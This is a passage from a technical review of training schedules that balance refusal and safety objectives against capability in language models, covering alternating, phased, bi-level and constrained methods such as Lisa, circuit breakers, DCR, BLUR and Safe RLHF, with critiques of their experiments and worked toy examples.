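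ALRIGHT uses the weight λ to minimize a weighted sum of the two losses, while MAXRIGHT uses it to make the two weighted shortfalls equal. If the developer in the one-parameter example gives suppression a weight of 0.75, minimizing the weighted sum gives θ = −0.50. MAXRIGHT would settle near −0.27, where three times the suppression loss equals the capability loss. A developer who switches methods therefore has to choose λ again.

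Checking both losses at every step would use up much of the computing time that alternation saves, so Fernando and colleagues check both only every k steps. Between checks, they update the recorded loss only for the objective they are training. With k = 1, runs on a small model were slow but stayed close to the intended balance. With k = 1,000, the model swung back and forth between the objectives and drifted away from a good compromise, much as the one-parameter model does with long blocks. They used k = 10 in the main experiments.

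### Results on Pythia and Llama

Fernando and colleagues tested ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT on the open models Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B. They compared both methods with sequential training and with a blended objective they call Mix.

On Pythia, the order of the stages mattered more than their length. When instruction tuning came second, the sequential models were biased towards it even after five epochs of preference learning and only one of instruction tuning. ALRIGHT and Mix both produced well-spread trade-offs between the two objectives as λ changed. MAXRIGHT came closest to matching, on each loss, a model trained on that loss alone.

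In the sequential runs on Llama, instruction tuning came first. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's response to the reference response in the preference dataset. The columns correspond to λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For sequential training, they correspond to 3, 2 and 1 epochs of instruction tuning out of 4.

| Method | MMLU, % (0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75) | Win rate, % (0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75) |
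|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 |
| Mix | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 |

All three joint methods had far higher win rates than sequential training. Averaged over the three settings, the rates were 61% for sequential training, 85% for Mix, 87% for ALRIGHT and 85% for MAXRIGHT.

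The differences among the joint methods are much harder to interpret. Nearly all the win rates are consistent with scoring 320 prompts and allowing ties. With that many prompts, the sampling error of a single win rate would be about two percentage points, as large as ALRIGHT's average lead over Mix. Mix also has the highest single win rate. On MMLU, ALRIGHT's average lead is 1.2 points, but its score drops by two points and then rises by nearly three as the weight λ increases, which looks more like noise than an effect of λ.

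Even the large gap between joint and sequential training should be interpreted carefully. In the Pythia experiment with the same order of stages, the sequential model did better than the joint ones on the preference loss, as expected when preference learning comes last. Its low win rate on Llama is therefore probably due to forgetting what instruction tuning had taught. Fernando and colleagues' examples support this. Asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model answered "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks." and then pretended to produce a worm, while the ALRIGHT model gave an organised list. GPT-4 Turbo apparently favoured detailed, instruction-style answers, so the win rate is a poor measure of how well each model learned the preferences.

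The joint runs stopped when they reached a target based partly on an earlier ALRIGHT run, while the sequential runs had no such rule. A sequential run that stopped its second stage at the best moment might have kept more of what it learned in the first.

The savings in computing time are clearer. Compared with the matching sequential runs, Mix took up to 53% longer on Pythia and up to 58% longer on Llama. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little time and were sometimes faster than sequential training. Mix probably takes longer partly because each step processes a batch of each kind, which is more work than an alternating step does. It is therefore unclear whether Mix needs more computing time to reach the same result, which is what matters to a developer.

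Alternating would save less computation in most refusal training. When both objectives use the same loss function, refusals and ordinary answers can share a batch, so blending them needs no second computation. The saving should matter more when a developer teaches refusal through preferences and capability through example answers, or combines an unlearning loss with ordinary training.

Besides alternation and blending, another proposed remedy for forgetting between stages is to merge the models from before and after the second stage by averaging their parameters. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists this approach alongside Fernando and colleagues' joint training, but in its own experiments, such merging failed to reduce forgetting even in a simple case with two models.

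### Alternating safety data with a customer's data

The most direct evidence on harmful compliance comes from *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which studies how a company can safely fine-tune a model on a customer's data when some of that data is harmful. As a defence, the company can keep returning to its own safety data while it trains on the customer's. The loss on the safety data is then the suppression objective, and the loss on the customer's data is the capability objective, although some of the customer's examples work directly against suppression.

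Huang and colleagues call the simple version bi-state optimisation. It takes K₁ steps on safety data, then K₂ steps on customer data, and repeats. They started with Llama-2-7B, without its maker's chat training, and taught it safe behaviour on 10,000 examples. Of the 5,000 examples in the customer's data, 90% came from SST-2, a task of labelling sentences as positive or negative, and 10% were harmful. The harm score is the percentage of the model's answers that a moderation model flagged as unsafe when it was tested on 1,000 unseen malicious instructions.

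| Safety steps / customer steps | Harm score, % |
|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 34.0 |
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 |
| 700 / 300 | 42.2 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 |
| 300 / 700 | 46.4 |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4 |
| 0 / 1,000 | 51.6 |

The model's harm score was already about 34% before the customer's training, and training on the customer's data alone raised it by nearly 18 points. Splitting the steps equally between safety and the customer's data prevented about a third of that rise, while 100 safety steps in every 1,000 prevented less than a fifth. A company would prefer few safety steps, because each one adds to the cost of a customer's job.

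To explain the weak protection, Huang and colleagues measured drift, which is how far the parameters move from the end of one block to the end of the next. Drift was smallest with 900 safety steps and 100 customer steps, also the only allocation in which the combined gradient of the two losses kept falling towards zero. They suspect that during a long customer block the model moves towards parameters that suit only the customer's data, and that a short safety block can't reverse this.

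The experiment can't separate the effect of drift from that of the data balance, because each row of the table changes both. Even without alternation, a weighted sum with a weight of 0.1 on safety would protect less than one with a weight of 0.5. Every reported allocation adds up to 1,000 steps, so the experiment didn't test one safety step followed by nine customer steps. That schedule would keep the balance of the 100/900 schedule but make the blocks a hundred times shorter. The worked example suggests that it would be much closer to a weighted sum. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the harm came from long blocks.

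### Limiting the drift between blocks

Huang and colleagues kept the long blocks and limited the drift. Their method, Lisa, adds a proximal term to each loss, which penalises the model for moving away from where the previous block ended. With w for the model's parameters, each round solves two problems in turn:

w̃ = argmin_w [L_safety(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_old‖²]

w_new = argmin_w [L_customer(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃‖²]

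Here w_old is the model at the end of the last customer block, w̃ is the model after the safety block, and ρ sets the strength of the pull. In practice each "argmin" is an approximate solution after K₁ or K₂ steps.

In the one-parameter example, if the safety optimum is at −1, the customer's is at 1, and every block runs to convergence, θ jumps between −1 and 1 without a proximal term. Adding the term makes θ settle into a cycle between −1/(1 + 2ρ) and 1/(1 + 2ρ). The cycle is ±0.33 for ρ = 1 and ±0.05 for ρ = 10, so with a strong enough proximal term, even a block that runs indefinitely behaves like a single step.

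Huang and colleagues also proved that Lisa converges if ρ is larger than L, a bound on how quickly the gradients can change, under some further conditions on the losses. The guarantee is weaker than it first appears. The proof assumes that every block finds an exact solution, and the quantity that goes to zero is

‖∇L_safety(w̃) + ∇L_customer(w_new)‖

The two gradients come from different models, one at the end of each block. In the example, L is 1, so ρ = 2 meets the condition, and θ cycles between −0.2 and 0.2. The safety gradient at −0.2 is 0.8 and the customer gradient at 0.2 is −0.8, so they cancel. But the company would deliver the model at 0.2, where the gradient of the sum is 0.4, so that model isn't at the best compromise. The theorem therefore shows that the cycle settles, but not that it settles where a blended run would.

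Huang and colleagues compared Lisa with ordinary fine-tuning, plain bi-state optimisation and VLGuard, which blends the two objectives by mixing safety examples into the customer's data. Both alternating methods used 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps. The table lists the harm score first and performance on the customer's task second, both in per cent.

| Experiment (average) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mixing | Bi-state | Lisa |
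|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, five shares of harmful data | 48.3 / 95.3 | 43.3 / 95.3 | 46.1 / 95.2 | 39.6 / 94.8 |
| GSM8K mathematics, three models | 51.0 / 17.7 | 48.1 / 17.1 | 46.5 / 17.9 | 36.2 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B, four tasks | 47.3 / 63.9 | 42.9 / 62.8 | 43.6 / 63.0 | 37.5 / 63.7 |

Plain alternation with long blocks was no better overall than mixing. It did worse on SST-2, better on mathematics and about the same on Mistral. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because about one in six examples in the mixed runs was a safety example (1,000 added to 5,000 customer examples), while only one in ten steps in the alternating runs was a safety step. Alternation also had little computational advantage here, since both losses have the same form. It took about 119 seconds per 1,000 steps, compared with 122 for mixing, and used slightly more memory.

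Lisa reduced harm substantially in all three experiments. For example, the bi-state model, trained with plain alternation, answered a question about stealing the engine from someone's car by advising the user to drain the oil and pull the engine out with a chain. The Lisa model replied that this was against the law. On mathematics, Lisa lowered accuracy from 23.0% with plain alternation to 17.9% on Llama-2-7B, and from 7.4% to 2.4% on the smaller OPT-2.7B, but raised it from 23.4% to 28.0% on Mistral.

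Much of Lisa's protection seems to come from its proximal term. In the SST-2 experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the safety data and kept only this term. The average harm score dropped to 32.5%, the lowest of all, but accuracy also dropped, to 87.0%. They attribute both drops to the term holding the model near its starting point, which was already fairly safe but untrained for the task. Adding the safety blocks back raised accuracy to 94.8% and harm to 39.6%. With 10% harmful data, strengthening the proximal term by raising ρ from 0 to 10 cut harm from 49.0% to 36.3% and accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%.

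Lisa therefore makes a good case for staying close to a safe model during fine-tuning, but a weaker one for alternation. A developer could add a similar distance penalty to a blended objective. The closest method Huang and colleagues tested is EWC, which penalises distance from the original safe model without alternating or using safety data. On SST-2, it kept the average harm score at 42.9%, but accuracy was only 18.2%, so the reference model has to be able to change during training. They did not test a changing reference model with mixed batches, which would have shown whether alternation itself helps.

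Lisa made the harm score less sensitive to how steps were divided between the two objectives. Across splits from 900/100 to 100/900, the score ranged from 35.3% to 40.9% with Lisa and from 37.3% to 48.4% without it. This may be Lisa's most useful property for a company that can run only a few safety steps. However, none of these experiments measured over-refusal. A model trained to label sentences could become far more reluctant to answer borderline requests without losing any accuracy on SST-2.

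### Whole epochs in machine unlearning

An early alternating method in unlearning used still longer blocks. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) introduced SCRUB in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* to make image classifiers forget selected training examples. SCRUB trains the new model to match the original on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set. They first combined both objectives in one loss, but it oscillated, which made it hard to optimise. So they alternated one epoch on the forget set with one on the retain set, and finished with extra epochs on the retain set to repair any damage.

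In the one-parameter example, finishing with retain epochs alone would undo the forgetting. It works in SCRUB because the forgetting largely survives a few more epochs on other images. But Kurmanji and colleagues found that with too few forget epochs, the model began to recognise the forgotten images again, and that without the extra retain epochs, it never reached a good balance between forgetting and retaining during the run. They also describe lowering the learning rate during training as crucial for controlling the oscillation. This fits the one-parameter example, where smaller steps shrink the cycle.

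In one test, Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 100 training images from two classes, trained a classifier, and then made it forget those images. Before forgetting, the classifier confused the two classes 92 times on the test images. SCRUB reduced this to about 20, close to the 18 of a model retrained from scratch without the mislabelled images. NegGrad+, which trains on a weighted sum of a retain loss and a negated forget loss, reduced it only to 69. The weight had been tuned, but the two methods also use different losses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of alternating.

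The oscillation that motivated alternating in SCRUB may be milder when refusal and capability losses are summed, because a refusal loss has a natural end point and SCRUB's forget loss, like gradient ascent, does not.

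## The case for phases and gradually changing weights

A schedule that trains in a few long stages, or changes the objectives' weights according to a preset plan, is often called a curriculum. The main argument for it is that a model has to learn some things before the next stage can work.

Reinforcement learning can't teach a model to think carefully about harmful requests if the model never does so by chance, because there is nothing to reward. *SAVeR²* (2026) therefore describes a staged method for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The first stage fine-tunes the model to include safety considerations in that thinking. The second selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and only the third uses reinforcement learning. The selection helps because the third stage compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when they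 all earn the same reward.

A prerequisite like this justifies an order, but it doesn't require the first objective to stop when the second begins.

### Shifting the weights during a run

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, changed the weights gradually. Unlike ordinary refusal training, their method disrupts a harmful answer while the model is producing it, and the result can be incoherent text instead of a refusal. The method acts on representations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

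The suppression objective, which they call the rerouting loss, compares how the trained model and a frozen copy of the original represent harmful text. It is the cosine similarity of the two representations, with negative values counted as zero, so it is lowest when they are at right angles. The capability objective, or retain loss, is the distance between the two models' representations of ordinary text. At step t of T, the total is

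L = α(1 − t/2T)·L_reroute + α(t/2T)·L_retain

For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The weight on the rerouting loss starts near 10, falls to 7.5 halfway through, and ends at 5, while the weight on the retain loss rises from near 0 to 2.5 and then 5. The retain loss therefore never gets more weight than the rerouting loss. The only reason they give for the schedule is that it balances the two goals.

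The formulas suggest a more specific reason. At the start the two models are identical, so the cosine similarity is at its maximum, where its gradient is zero. The gradient stays small until the representations have turned some way from the original. The retain loss is a plain distance, so it pulls back equally hard however small the deviation. If the two losses had equal weights from the start, the retain loss might keep the model near its original state before rerouting could take effect. Confirming this would require a training run with constant weights.

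Without an obstacle of that kind, the schedule would make little difference to the final model. In the one-parameter example used for block length, suppose the model starts at the capability optimum, θ = 1, and trains for 150 steps of size 0.1 with these shifting weights and α = 1. The parameter falls to about −0.78 after 33 steps, then rises to −0.06 by the end. A constant blend with equal weights finishes at 0, and one with the schedule's average weights, ¾ and ¼, finishes at −0.50. A fair test of the schedule would therefore need at least two constant-weight runs, one with its final weights and one with its average weights.

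The circuit breakers themselves worked well. Averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack, the harmful-compliance rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 8.05 to 8.00. On 500 harmless requests from real users, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama, even though the retain set included XSTest's borderline prompts.

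In their ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a method), Zou and colleagues varied the data and the form of the loss, but not the schedule. Another of their comparisons suggests that much of the protection doesn't depend on the schedule. They used the same data to train a small classifier on the original Mistral's representations, which involves no weights to schedule, and stopped any answer it flagged as harmful. In five test conditions, average compliance was 80.6% for the original model, 14.3% with the classifier and 11.2% with circuit breakers, at nearly the same over-refusal rate. The attackers didn't try to fool the classifier, so the test was easier for it.

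### Separating harmful from borderline requests first

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for order in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They studied pairs of harmful and borderline requests, such as "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" and "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" During ordinary safety training, refusals of both kinds rose together.

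To explain this, they estimated how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the first word of the model's response to another. Like Chen and colleagues, they found a close connection between harmful and borderline prompts that stayed roughly constant throughout safety training. If ordinary safety training doesn't weaken this connection, the model would have to learn to distinguish harmful from borderline prompts beforehand.

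Their method, DCR, adds a stage before safety training for this purpose. The added stage trains on 500 harmful and 250 borderline prompts with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of prompts from the same group and pushes the two groups apart. The loss applies at a middle layer, and the layers after it stay frozen. The second stage is ordinary safety training, and DCR leaves its blended objective unchanged. This stage uses 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

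Lu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the similarity of two prompts' representations limits how much the prompts can influence each other. Lowering this limit doesn't guarantee less influence, but they measured a substantial drop in influence after the contrastive stage.

They compared DCR with ordinary safety training and with a version that added the borderline prompts and helpful answers to the safety data. The table's first figure is the average compliance on four sets of borderline requests, and the second is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge model rated safe. The averages leave out XSTest because DCR trained on the same 250 prompts.

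| Model | Ordinary safety training, % | Borderline prompts added, % | DCR, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.5 / 72 | 77.5 / 77 | 88.3 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 / 95 | 77.5 / 95 | 88.0 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.8 / 93 | 81.8 / 91 | 91.5 / 91 |

DCR made the models answer about ten percentage points more of the borderline requests than either alternative, with little or no loss of safety. But the models lost some capability. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred DCR's answers to those of the ordinary model only 46% of the time.

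These comparisons show that borderline prompts in the data don't fully explain the gain, but not that the order mattered, because DCR introduced a new loss as well as a new stage. Adding the same contrastive loss to safety training at a constant weight would test whether the order mattered.

Chen and colleagues came close to running that test. They retrained DCR on their own data. As an ablation of their own method, they also trained models with a similar contrastive loss blended in at a fixed weight of 0.1. The first figure below is average compliance on five borderline test sets, and the second is the safety score on the 100 JailbreakBench prompts.

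| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, % | DCR, % | Blended contrastive loss, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 76.0 / 96 | 77.4 / 89 | 80.6 / 95 |
| Llama-2-7B | 85.5 / 96 | 86.3 / 94 | 86.3 / 96 |
| Llama-2-13B | 84.0 / 97 | 81.4 / 94 | 85.1 / 96 |

The blended version did at least as well as DCR on both measures for every model. But Chen and colleagues started from chat models that had already had safety training, so the contrastive stage could no longer come first. They also applied the blended loss at the last layer instead of a middle one. Their results suggest that a separate stage isn't necessary for models that already refuse, but they didn't test whether it helps models that haven't yet learned to refuse.

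### Forgetting and recovering in whole epochs

Seo, Kim and Han (2024) used long turns for a different reason. In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, they argue that optimising a forget loss and a retain loss together may cause destructive interference. Their method, MUDA, alternates an epoch of forgetting with an epoch of recovery, as SCRUB does, and repeats the pair until training settles. They tested unlearning in image classifiers, not language models or refusal.

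A classifier that has never seen a class, such as horses, represents images of it in much the same way as images of the classes it knows. One loss in the forget phase therefore moves the representations of the forgotten images into the directions that the retained images mainly use. A second loss trains the classifier towards its own current output, with the probability of the forgotten class set to zero and the rest rescaled. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss has a natural end point. The recovery phase is ordinary training on a sample of retained images as large as the forget set.

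Accuracy on the forgotten class is a poor test of this method. Seo and colleagues cut that accuracy from 92.9% to zero on the image dataset CIFAR-10 by retraining only the last layer, which left the underlying representations intact. They trained a new last layer on each unlearned model to see how much information about the class remained.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Forgotten class, % | Retained classes, % |
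|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Retrained without the class | 65.4 | 92.1 |
| MUDA | 66.4 | 92.3 |
| SCRUB | 74.7 | 92.0 |
| Gradient ascent alternating with retain epochs | 75.8 | 91.6 |

MUDA came very close to the retrained classifier. The method in the last row also switches every epoch, yet it left much more of the class recoverable, so the difference must come from the losses or their settings, not from alternating. Results also varied by dataset. On CIFAR-100, MUDA reached 37.0% on the forgotten class, well below the retrained classifier's 50.8%, so it removed more than training without that data would.

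Seo and colleagues tested each forget loss separately but didn't compare their alternating phases with training on the sum of the same losses, so their results don't test their claim about interference. The claim is plausible, since SCRUB's developers also saw oscillation when they combined their losses.

### Ranking the objectives instead of weighting them

A developer can also give one objective priority without giving it a separate stage. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, argue that unlearning calls for this when the law or safety demands that information go, because incomplete removal is then unacceptable. With f for the forget loss and r for the retain loss, their goal is to

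minimise r(θ) over all θ that minimise f(θ)

This is a bi-level problem. The retain loss only chooses among models that already forget as well as possible.

In their illustration, the forget loss f is |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, which is at its minimum everywhere between −1 and 1, and the retain loss r is (θ − 2)². The bi-level solution is θ = 1, the point in that range nearest to 2. The weighted sum r + λf has the same solution for every λ of 1 or more, although they use the example to distinguish the two problems. The two approaches differ more when the forget loss is smooth, because its slope approaches zero near its minimum. With any fixed weight, the solution then usually falls slightly short of that minimum.

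Solving one problem inside another would be expensive for a language model, so BLUR approximates it with a single update:

u = γ∇f + ∇r − (⟨∇f, ∇r⟩ / ‖∇f‖²)∇f

The last term removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient. What remains can't affect forgetting to first order, so γ sets the speed of forgetting. With the gradients from the two-parameter example, (3, 1) for capability and (−1, 2) for suppression, and γ = 1, the update is (1.8, 3.4). It lowers the capability loss by about 8.8η and the suppression loss by about 5η, compared with 9η and 4η for the equal blend. A weighted sum with weights of 1 for capability and 1.2 for suppression gives the same step, so BLUR amounts to recalculating one weight at every step.

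It nevertheless produces something like phases. In a run on MUSE-News, which tests whether a model can forget news articles, the model first stopped reproducing the articles word for word, then gradually recovered the knowledge it was meant to keep. With a constant weight, the combined step kept switching which objective it favoured.

Of these four designs, BLUR has the most direct comparison with constant weights, because Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the same pairs of losses with both methods. For MUSE, they used NPO as the forget loss, which lowers the probability of an unwanted answer relative to the original model. For WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, they used RMU, which pushes the representations of hazardous text in a random direction. The table gives scores for knowledge to forget, then knowledge to keep.

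| Test | Original model | Constant weights | BLUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News | 63.9 / 55.2 | 43.9 / 37.5 | 29.0 / 46.7 |
| MUSE-Books | 59.4 / 66.9 | 0.0 / 31.8 | 0.0 / 52.7 |
| WMDP biosecurity / MMLU | 63.7 / 58.1 | 31.2 / 57.1 | 26.9 / 57.0 |

On both MUSE tests, BLUR kept much more of the knowledge it was meant to retain, and on MUSE-News it also removed more of the targeted knowledge. The gain on WMDP was smaller. In their chart of the trade-off on MUSE-News, Reisizadeh and colleagues tried a range of fixed weights for a method based on gradient ascent, but not for NPO, the stronger baseline. A better weight for NPO might have closed part of its gap with BLUR.

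Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, object that bi-level methods have no threshold for when forgetting is sufficient. BLUR's results support this objection. A model retrained without the news articles scored 33.1 on questions about them, while BLUR scored 29.0, so BLUR went further than unlearning requires.

The same problem could be worse in refusal training. Training can always make refusals of harmful requests slightly more probable, and a strict ranking would put that gain ahead of answering any number of borderline requests. Reisizadeh and colleagues say that the ranking can be reversed but that this worked less well on their datasets. They give no figures.

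### When a later stage erases an earlier one

The main objection to long stages is that the model may forget in one stage what it learned in an earlier one. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied this in reasoning models. They took s1.1-32B, an existing open model trained from Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked reasoning, and fine-tuned it for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples. One safety dataset, SafeChain, contains long reasoning before each response. The other, DirectRefusal, always has the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the table, reasoning accuracy is the average of three mathematics and science tests, and the harm score is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

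| Stage | Reasoning accuracy, % | Harm score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Each stage undid gains from the one before. Reasoning training more than tripled the harm score. DirectRefusal then almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. On a third model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing the harm score.

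Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy the "safety tax" and suggest that it may be unavoidable when one stage follows the other. But their experiment is close to a worst case, because the safety stage contained no reasoning problems. Nothing in it trained the model to keep its reasoning ability, and the thousand examples that stop after one sentence may have taught it to reason less. They note that DeepSeek, whose training of R1 inspired their two stages, aimed to refine reasoning as well as safety in its safety stage. They also used only supervised fine-tuning and caution that the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

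One of their examples suggests over-refusal, which they did not measure. They treat "what is the f word in spanish?" as a harmful question, and the DirectRefusal model declined to answer it, although a language learner might reasonably ask.

Supporters of phases have two main replies. The first is replay, or keeping some data from the earlier stage in the later one. DCR's second stage has 20 ordinary instructions for every refusal, and the circuit-breaker schedule ends with both losses at equal weight, so neither method trains on refusals alone. Lisa applies the same idea in the other direction by returning to safety data while it trains on a customer's data. Replay should reduce the capability lost to refusal training, but it also makes the later stage a blended objective, and the developer must still choose its weight, which is now the share of replayed data.

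The second reply is to finish with a short stage of training on retained data, as SCRUB does. This is riskier for refusal, because the reasoning training in *Safety Tax* was also a stage of pure capability training, and it removed much of the model's safety. The developer needs to check harmful compliance as well as capability during this final stage, to stop in time and avoid the long, unmonitored second stage in Fernando and colleagues' proof.

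Other remedies limit what the later stage can change. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better trade-off, which is hard to reconcile with the large capability loss caused by DirectRefusal, whose examples contain only one sentence of reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one group compared several remedies and found that merging models worked best, though a small loss of capability remained.

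## The case for a constraint with an adjustable weight

A constraint lets the developer set the acceptable amount of harm before training, whereas with a weighted sum, an alternating schedule or a series of phases, the developer finds out how much harm the model does only after training it.

### Stating a level instead of a weight

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a non-negotiable requirement should enter training as a constraint level. Anyone can test whether a finished model meets a constraint such as complying with at most 1% of harmful requests, but a penalty weight of 0.2 doesn't correspond to any particular result that could be tested.

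Their argument is partly about accountability. Raising the limit from 1% to 3% visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering the weight on safety from 0.2 to 0.15 might relax it just as much but looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. With a fixed weight, training can produce a model that gives a few unsafe responses in exchange for being modestly more helpful, without anyone having decided to accept that.

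A constraint also needs less tuning than a fixed penalty weight. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. One penalty weight left 85% of the parameters in use and another left only 25%, so the right weight lay between them. They repeatedly halved the interval and needed five more runs, seven in total, to get within one percentage point of the target. A constrained method can reach the target in a single run.

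In another experiment, the average probability that a classifier gave to one of two classes had to be at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used an adjustable weight and tried the same 20 values as its step size, 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy in those runs was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. The adjustable weight added about 5% to the training time in this experiment and less than 2% in the other.

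Neither experiment involved a language model, and the second makes the adjustable weight look somewhat better than it is. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable value, so a few more runs would probably have been enough to find one.

Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge several counterarguments. A penalty describes a soft preference better than a constraint does, especially when there is no clear threshold. Fixed weights are simpler to implement and often work well enough. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies add more settings. A model can also satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. They reply that a weighted sum is just as noisy and non-convex, and that its results do not necessarily generalise any better.

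Refusal training involves both requirements and preferences. Most developers would treat refusing to help with a chemical weapon as a requirement, whereas the politeness of the refusal is a preference. Limiting over-refusal could be either, depending on whether the developer has promised customers a maximum rate.

### How the multiplier finds the weight

Suppose a developer wants the most capable model whose suppression loss is no higher than a limit ε:

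minimise L_cap(θ) subject to L_sup(θ) ≤ ε

The Lagrangian puts the goal and the limit into one expression, using a multiplier λ that cannot be negative:

ℒ(θ, λ) = L_cap(θ) + λ(L_sup(θ) − ε)

Suppose an opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 to make this expression as large as possible. If the model meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only L_cap. If the model exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise λ to make the expression arbitrarily large. The model that keeps the expression smallest against this opponent is therefore the most capable one within the limit.

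Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so training takes small steps for both λ and θ. The slope of ℒ with respect to λ is L_sup − ε, the amount by which the model exceeds the limit. The multiplier moves up its slope, and the model's parameters move down theirs:

λ ← [λ + η_λ(L_sup − ε)]₊

θ ← θ − η(∇L_cap + λ∇L_sup)

The symbol [·]₊ sets negative values to zero. The limit ε doesn't appear in the model's step because it is a constant, so its gradient is zero. That step is the same as in a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on capability and λ on suppression. If the multiplier's step size η_λ is zero, λ stays at its starting value and the method becomes a fixed weighted sum.

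The one-parameter example used for block length shows how the weight adjusts. Its capability loss is lowest at θ = 1 and its suppression loss at θ = −1. If the limit on L_sup is 0.125, the best permitted model is at θ = −0.5. The table shows the first five updates when training starts at θ = 1 and λ = 0, with η = 0.1 and η_λ = 1.

| Update | θ | L_sup | Excess over limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
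| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 3.07 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 3.62 |
| 4 | −0.17 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 3.84 |
| 5 | −0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 3.91 |

The excess shrinks each time, but λ keeps rising because it accumulates past violations. It starts to fall at the seventh update, when L_sup has dropped to 0.11. After about 100 updates, λ settles at 3 and θ at −0.5.

A fixed weight of 3 would lead to the same model here, although there may be no such weight when the losses are non-convex. But it is hard for the developer to know that the weight should be 3. Limits of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.02 require weights of 1, 3 and 9, so the right weight for one limit is a poor guide to the weight for another. Multiplying L_cap by ten would multiply all three weights by ten but leave the limits unchanged.

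The multiplier's update uses only the size of the violation, not its gradient. A developer could therefore update the multiplier using a measured rate, such as the share of harmful requests the model helps with, and update the model using a smooth loss. In practice, researchers have mostly used a loss or a score from another model for both updates.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an influential early use of this method in language models, applied it to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers had usually asked people to rank responses by overall quality, which forced them to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to rank responses separately on each, and to label whether a response was harmful in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on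 safety, compared with 62% on a combined ranking.

They used these judgements to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harm. The cost model's training pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below zero. Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less, but this is hard to enforce in reinforcement learning. They therefore limited the average cost:

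maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ limit

The limit was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. The multiplier's update, based on a moving average of the cost, was

ln λ ← ln λ + η_λ·λ·(average cost − limit)

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, so the penalty on harm can shrink but never reaches zero. With the settings from the third round, an average cost 2 above the limit would raise λ from 1 to about 1.08. Dai and colleagues also divided the model's step by 1 + λ, which keeps the step from growing as λ rises. With this scaling, a λ of 3 gives harm a weight of ¾ and helpfulness a weight of ¼.

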